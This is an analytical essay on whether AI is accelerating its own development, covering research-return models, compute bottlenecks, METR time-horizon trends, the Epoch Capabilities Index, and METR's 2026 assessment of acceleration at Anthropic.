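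The estimates also rely on old data. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in the six months before July 2026. If research input is now growing much faster than it used to and efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, returns are lower than they were.

Tadepalli has a more basic objection to using a single r. The standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much AI labor the chips can supply, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

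An intelligence explosion requires AI to get cheaper and to take over more research tasks, both fast enough. If a company's AI gets cheaper but can't take over more tasks, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If the AI takes over more tasks without getting cheaper, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more work.

To measure capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. Tadepalli then estimates how much work consists of long tasks, using the 96 tasks in METR's test set on which METR timed skilled people. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the 1 it must exceed to pass its test. The return would still be about 1.4 if long tasks were as common as Tadepalli's range allows.

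In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time, and the efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model covers only whether AI labor can replace human labor, so a shortage of chips for training or experiments would be an additional obstacle.

### Can AI labor make up for a shortage of chips?

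Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, a company with plenty of AI researchers can manage with few chips. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, and extra researchers are useless once all the chips are in use. The formula with a constant α is the intermediate case where σ is 1.

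Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ, which measures how easily labor and compute can substitute for each other, for frontier AI research. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so a limited supply of chips need not stop AI research from speeding itself up. Their second model accounted for the fact that experiments at the scale of the newest models keep needing more compute, so a company with ten times as many chips may be able to run no more of them than before. In this model σ was close to zero, and an intelligence explosion would need chips to grow along with AI labor.

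So the result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Companies clearly value experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its products. This doesn't rule out replacing experiments with labor, because a better researcher might have known to skip many of them.

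Training compute could also limit progress. In recent work discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only if the company has enough training compute to exploit them, so progress would eventually stop without new chips. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building larger models every year, and a company short of chips would look for different ones.

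Besides a shortage of chips, wasted work and a lack of data could also limit progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because the more agents and computing power a company puts on a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated. This is mostly an argument that λ in the equation is well below 1. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

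The loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If some low-level code uses chips at 50% of their potential, AI can at most double the code's speed, however good the AI gets. AI may be best at this kind of optimization because the results are easy to check. Once those gains run out, progress would depend on the parts of research that AI doesn't help with. Alternatively, AI might keep getting better at optimizing algorithms but not much better at the other things people want from it, so the acceleration would barely affect the economy.

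### Cotra works backward from a doubling

The arguments above try to predict a speedup from its causes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead starts from METR's November assessment that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and works out how much faster its researchers must be working.

Cotra first separates software from chips. Suppose half of normal growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, effective compute can grow twice as fast only if algorithms improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

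She then separates labor from experiments, assuming that they matter equally and that experiment compute hasn't grown unusually fast. α is then one half, and progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labor. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, research labor has to be 4 to 9 times as productive.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been progressing faster for several months, so it has already used up ideas it would normally have reached later. She therefore raises her estimate to perhaps 10 times, which seems reasonable under the standard equation. If r and λ are both 1 and efficiency normally triples each year, three months of improving at 2.5 times the usual pace raises the required labor uplift from about 6 times to about 14 times.

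Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because people in a team duplicate work and have to coordinate. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is surprisingly close to her estimate, although such self-reports have often been too high.

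Labor's share is the assumption that matters most. The uplift before the last adjustment is only about 3 to 5 if labor's share is two-thirds instead of half, and 8 to 27 if it is one-third. But if labor's share is small, AI must already be helping researchers enormously to explain the doubling, and more help will add relatively little. So a large uplift today isn't by itself a reason to expect an explosion.

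Cotra's main conclusion, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, requires the uplift to keep compounding, but her derivation doesn't show that it will. With labor's share at one half and the supply of chips fixed, r would have to exceed 2 for the compounding to continue. The supply isn't fixed, and better AI may raise the quality of research as well as its speed, but both are further assumptions.

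### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluded in September that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks that AI's impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology.

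His calculation uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which breaks the strength of the loop into three factors:

- **Return to research.** They set this to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- **Capability gained from efficiency.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Past models imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
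- **Research gained from capability.** This is how much each ECI point adds to research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points. With a return of 1, that gain has to roughly double research effort to produce the next doubling, which works out to about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would have been strong enough if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

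Cunningham and colleagues estimated the true figure from models' progress since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Capability had since risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. This implies that each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop has a bit over half the strength it needs.

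Naam's shortfall is much larger. In the same model, if the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, doubling efficiency adds only 7–15% to research effort. With the other two factors unchanged, AI would have multiplied total research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 since February 2025. This is possible because engineers' labor is only part of research. If labor's share is one-third, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by about 1.6, which gives a shortfall of about 5. Labor's share, which is also the number that matters most in Cotra's argument, can therefore account for most of the difference between "nearly strong enough" and "far too weak".

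Evidence since September makes the loop look stronger. If uplift at Anthropic rose from 4 in April to 10 or 12 in the autumn, and all of it counts as research effort, each ECI point met the 15% threshold as long as models gained no more than about seven points in that time. If labor's share is one-third, the limit is only two or three points. Models have gained an average of about six points per half-year since February 2025, and recently they have been improving faster than that. The new figures could therefore put the loop roughly at the threshold or leave it well short.

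They also come from different surveys with different questions. But they are consistent with Lifland and colleagues' inference, drawn from METR's assessment, that each recent ECI point has added more to research than earlier points did. Cunningham and colleagues expected this, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the feedback loop is getting stronger, an average over the past two years will understate its current strength. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. Of his claims, the one that there were no signs of acceleration has held up worst, at least for Anthropic.

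### Where the main models differ

Davidson's first model, from 2023, covered the wider economy as well as AI research. It estimated a takeoff of about three years, though *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the model's 80% range as 0.8 to 12.5 years. The software loop could explode or fizzle out, depending on r.

His later work with Eth assumes that AI has already fully automated AI research, and calculates what happens next. This keeps the mathematics simple but gives little indication of how close we are to full automation. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, people always keep some share of the tasks. An explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough, and we can try to measure today how fast it is shrinking.

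In 2026 Davidson and other economists extended the analysis to several loops at once. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys chips and data that improve AI further. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an explosion alone may be able to sustain one together. For example, if the software loop had 60% of the strength needed and the loops through revenue had 50%, their total would be above the threshold. Showing that software alone can't sustain an explosion therefore doesn't rule one out, though loops that involve building chip factories and data centers would be slower.

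In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of compute for experiments makes better coding less useful, but better research taste compensates for this. Improvements in both make AI software more efficient, with diminishing returns, and the resulting increase in effective compute further improves coding and taste. Whether this feedback loop produces explosive progress depends heavily on how fast taste improves, which is even harder to measure than coding speed.

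In the typical simulation that matched the 1.7-fold speedup Lifland and colleagues inferred for November, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the remaining simulations developed more slowly, because the model usually produces a faster rise than 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Two measurements of the speedup some months apart are therefore more useful for forecasting than one.

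### How to measure the missing numbers

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experts disagree about a software explosion mainly because they lack good evidence, and that getting it will require experiments. Historical data are a poor substitute because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

The most direct test would be for an AI company to randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute its research teams get. If teams with more labor but no more compute kept making faster progress than the others, labor's share would be large. If they made almost no extra progress, research would need labor and compute in nearly fixed proportions, as in Whitfill and Wu's less favorable model. Such a trial would be expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, which would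 be cheaper and closer to the real question. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A second trial could measure how much a more capable model helps research by randomly giving some researchers a newer model and others an older one. Existing studies mostly compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't show how much one more ECI point helps.

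Tadepalli would start by measuring how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing this exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Companies could help a lot without running any experiments by publishing how much computation they have used to train models since 2024. They could also test their algorithms at several scales to show how much of the gains depends on having more chips.

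## Do capability trends show progress speeding up?

If AI is already speeding up its own development, models should be improving faster than they used to. Fast improvement alone wouldn't show a speedup, because anything that doubles on a regular schedule soon reaches enormous values.

Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour. The table shows how many months pass before it can do longer ones. With steady growth, the task length doubles every seven months. With a one-time speedup, the doubling time falls to three and a half months after the second doubling and stays there. With a continuing speedup, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

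| Task length | Steady growth | One-time speedup | Continuing speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 4 hours | 14 | 14 | 12.6 |
| 8 hours | 21 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| 16 hours | 28 | 21 | 20.7 |
| 32 hours | 35 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| 1,024 hours (about half a working year) | 70 | 42 | 31.2 |

A strong feedback loop would produce the continuing speedup. A better training method or a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could produce the one-time speedup. The two speedups stay within a month and a half of each other up to 32 hours, but they are almost 11 months apart at 1,024 hours. They are easy to confuse with a few years of noisy data.

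### How METR measures time horizons

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

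chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on three-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is three hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to give an agent without checking it.

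An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours. The people METR times are new to each task, so they are more like new hires than employees who know the project. The agent also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

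### Is the doubling time still shrinking?

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend from different starting dates.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
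| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting date, so growth sped up. Changing the tasks also made recent growth look about 20% faster, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are probably from a slightly different range of difficulty.

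Part of the speedup might come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour.

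The easy stretch can't explain the growth that came after it. Between February and November 2025, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months on average.

Forecasts based on the older trend soon looked too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

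Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, had calculated the same rate. Faisal's figures are secondhand, and METR's tasks have changed since January, so the two sets of figures can only be compared roughly. But going from about five hours to a working week in a year is three doublings, or one every four months, which also shows fast growth at a fairly constant rate. The doubling time fell sharply around 2024, and these figures show no sign that it is still falling.

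### Why the measurements are getting worse

A recent acceleration could be hard to detect. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or almost ten months of progress at the recent rate. When METR added the model in May, it also began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

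The problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed human attempts at five of them and estimated the rest. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, a few lucky or unlucky results can change its estimated time horizon a lot.

The overall trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Errors of a plausible size moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because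 their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes abilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none that were clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are closer to the parts of research that a computer can't grade, but they measure ability less precisely than software tasks do because people have to grade them and may disagree.

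### One bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain, a single benchmark can't separate two models that both score 0%, however different they are, and most benchmarks become too easy before anyone can see a long-run trend. Their solution is to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. In a simple version of this method:

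expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

The model's ability is θ, the benchmark's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5.

Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that were tested on several. Suppose one model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a much newer one scores 50% on a hard benchmark, and a third scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If a is 1, the third model's ability is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard one's. The benchmarks are therefore 3.6 units apart in difficulty, and the first two models are 3.6 units apart in ability. Epoch then rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

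Epoch AI estimates that the best public models improved on this measure by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, found that the frontier has since risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a one-time change. It used the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date.

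Progress had clearly sped up on all of these except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. In this fit, the slope of the public trend changed only once, but some curves that keep bending upward fit nearly as well, and Epoch couldn't pin down the exact growth rate.

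Models released since then seem to fit the straight line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The first reasoning models scored about 137 in September 2024 and 143 that December, so the average gain is roughly 13 to 15 points a year, depending on the starting point. This is only a rough check, because Epoch has changed the statistical model behind the index, as Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) describes.

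The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the industry's speedup in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled, both on the public index and on the internal version that Anthropic uses. AI agents were too weak to help much with research at the time of OpenAI's speedup. If training for reasoning caused that speedup, it could also have caused Anthropic's about a year later.

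A late start on reasoning is a serious alternative to the idea that Anthropic's AI sped up its own development. A lasting feedback loop should make Anthropic's trend line keep getting steeper, while a late start should steepen it once and then leave it straight. There is only about a year of data since the change, and the table at the start of this section shows how similar the two can look over that period. The public index also covers only released models, so an acceleration inside a laboratory would show up late.

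### Slower than *AI 2027*, but how much slower?

*AI 2027* assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so its scenario is a natural comparison for actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the progress the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. In July, they raised the estimate to about 75% based on a preliminary analysis, which would shorten the time to about 16 months.

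The average covers very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario expected 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion expected.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, and the scenario had expected a company to reach that level in June.
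- Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up research less than they had assumed, mostly because they now thought it had helped less at the start of 2025.

Progress in time horizons was either on schedule or well behind, depending on which prediction it is compared with. It was only 66% as fast as the curve on a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as a typical result from the model the graph was supposed to show. The mean across predictions also depends on the averaging method, and would have been 75% in February if each prediction, rather than each category, had been weighted equally.

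If the July revision reflects new events and not just better data, progress must have picked up. After nine months at 65% of the predicted pace, it would take six months at 90% to bring the average to 75%. Progress at 90% of the pace in *AI 2027* would be fast, since the scenario was on the fast side of what its authors expected.

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated that at a pace of 65%, the scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027. With slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their forecasts have since moved earlier.

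### More compute, or better-aimed training?

Progress can speed up because companies spend more on it. As progress sped up in 2024, companies were giving models more computing power to produce answers, doing more reinforcement learning, and training models to reason step by step. Larger training runs are a weaker explanation. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February was that no company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, although they were very unsure.

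Reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because companies had been spending so little on it. Suppose it uses 4% of a company's training compute, and the company increases it tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share is then 10% after one year, 25% after two and about 63% after three. After that, reinforcement learning can grow hardly any faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. This hadn't visibly happened by November 2026, but the prediction extends through 2027. If progress keeps its present speed after reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, this explanation will be much less plausible.

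Companies may also be training models for exactly what the benchmarks measure. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original task set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems. AI companies openly train models for both. Even if they don't have METR's graph in mind, this training could raise a model's horizon considerably by adding just one or two successes.

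WeirdML comes closest to a control group, because it limits models to five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them to work under those restrictions. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, as one would expect if better-targeted training explains much of the acceleration elsewhere. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

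There is also evidence that high scores overstate how useful a model is. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered more like real work. Those models are now old, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) more recently tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

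However, we can't infer how fast models are becoming more useful from their low usefulness. Each generation could fall short of an employee and still come closer than the last. To measure the rate of improvement, people would have to judge how several generations of models perform on the same realistic tasks.

A combined score can also hide large differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress. Mathematics therefore seems useful for detecting acceleration, but not for estimating how much progress in AI as a whole has sped up.

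### Does mathematics show what will happen to AI research?

AI has improved faster at mathematics than at almost anything else. In 2024 the best models could barely solve high school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they solved some open problems that few people had tried. By autumn they had produced hundreds of important results, some of them on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow.

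The flood of results shows that AI can do original work in a difficult field, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying ability has started improving faster. In the formula behind the ECI, with a equal to 1, a model whose ability is four units below a problem's difficulty has a 2% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 50% when ability equals difficulty, and to 88% when ability is two units higher. If many open problems are about equally hard, a model that improves at a constant rate will solve almost none of them for years and then most of them in quick succession.

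Patel thinks AI is about to make similar progress in AI research, and may match the best human researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He argues that AI's recent successes in mathematics have come from great persistence and from connecting ideas in different fields, and that AI research rewards the same abilities. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, but researchers had already been using its central idea, attention, to move information across long texts. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that tirelessly tried combinations of known ideas might find the next such improvement without any profound new theory.

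Useful work may even be harder to automate in mathematics than in AI research. Patel argues that mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so proving random conjectures has limited value to them, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work.

Software can confirm that a proof is right, but it is less clear what would confirm that a model has become more intelligent. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes the critic Cindy Wu, who says that defining a good measure is most of the work of building AGI, because an AI will find ways to score well on a bad one. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

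He adds that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for other language tasks and for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. An AI that optimized a method for a few measurable tasks might therefore improve performance on many others.

This answer is reasonable for improving on measures researchers already trust, but less convincing over a long period, because measures eventually stop being useful. METR has repeatedly had to replace its tasks, and designing new evaluations is one of the things models did badly in its November tests.

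**Data.** Wu also doubts that AI can supply the data for tasks that are hard to define. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. This may not support Wu, because most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from generating artificial text, which machine learning researchers do without experts in other fields. An AI that could replace those researchers could presumably do that work too. The study covers basic training on text, where raw material is plentiful, so it is weaker evidence about jobs that people rarely write down.

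**Research judgment.** Ord's objection that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions also applies here. Patel uses the same observation to argue the opposite, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. But mathematicians had chosen that problem as worth solving more than two decades earlier. AI companies have many more ideas than they can test, and nobody has ranked those ideas. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Patel's argument still holds if AI can make up for poor judgment by trying far more ideas.

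Trying far more ideas is cheap in mathematics but expensive in AI research. A computer can check a finished proof for very little money, while testing a change to a training method means training a model. Patel's study with Han was modest by the standards of an AI company, but it used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. A clear measure of success doesn't reduce that cost, so a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back AI research even though it didn't hold back mathematics.

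A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely accepts this. He says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't do his video editing. He expects the change to reach that reader indirectly, when AI that is unusually good at AI research fits as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that would be about six times the average pace since then. No public trend line shows progress that fast yet.

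## Is AI already speeding up research inside the laboratories?

Public trend lines cover only released models, so if AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear inside the companies first. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, after eleven weeks of work at the company.

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI. From August 12 to October 29, the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for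 unreleased models but didn't try the models, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it never asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some members disagreed, and METR said it would not be surprised by a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks whose results a computer or language model can grade.

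### How solid is the factor of two?

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of benchmark performance that includes models the company hasn't released. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated the previous trend at about 13.6 points a year, which would put the new one at roughly 26.

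The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it accounts only for errors in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about the difficulty of the tasks. A rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is a bigger gain in ability if the last tasks are much harder than the rest, and nobody knows exactly how much harder they are. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

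The benchmark scores alone can't establish that the pace of progress has doubled, because they are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration (a factor of 1.1) to almost a tripling (2.9). METR's confidence in a doubling depends on other evidence, most of which is not public.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to trust the higher figure more.

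Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so even an ordinary pace afterward would look like a speedup. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got the gains from reasoning about a year after OpenAI got them in 2024.

The trend may instead have jumped once and then continued at its old slope. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. A single jump of that size would make a normal year's progress look 1.4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only one point above the trend, within the margin of error. But Opus 4.7 was the weaker of the two models, so its score is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

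The newer internal models are better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a case for one jump at Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. METR was more cautious and said only that these models made a lasting change more plausible. The estimates have also risen as Anthropic has built more models. In September Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The system card for a later model, which describes its abilities and risks, implied about 1.7, and adding the latest internal models raised that to 1.9. These estimates share most of their data, so they aren't independent, but a single jump in the spring would have become less visible by now.

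### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

METR confidently ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic had started increasing its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

The table shows how much of the increase in each benchmark estimate would come from AI if AI's share were 80%. For example, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.

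| Analysis | Speed of progress, compared with before | Speed if only AI's contribution counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The main analysis gives a figure of 1.7, the same one Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts earlier. If they had used the figure for all developers instead, the speedup due to AI would have been less than half as large.

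METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI. If AI accounts for most of the speedup a year later, either the other factors faded as AI's contribution grew, or AI added a good deal on top of them. Monthly figures might show which happened, but as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

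In the interviews, one researcher said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, but that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. METR understood that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

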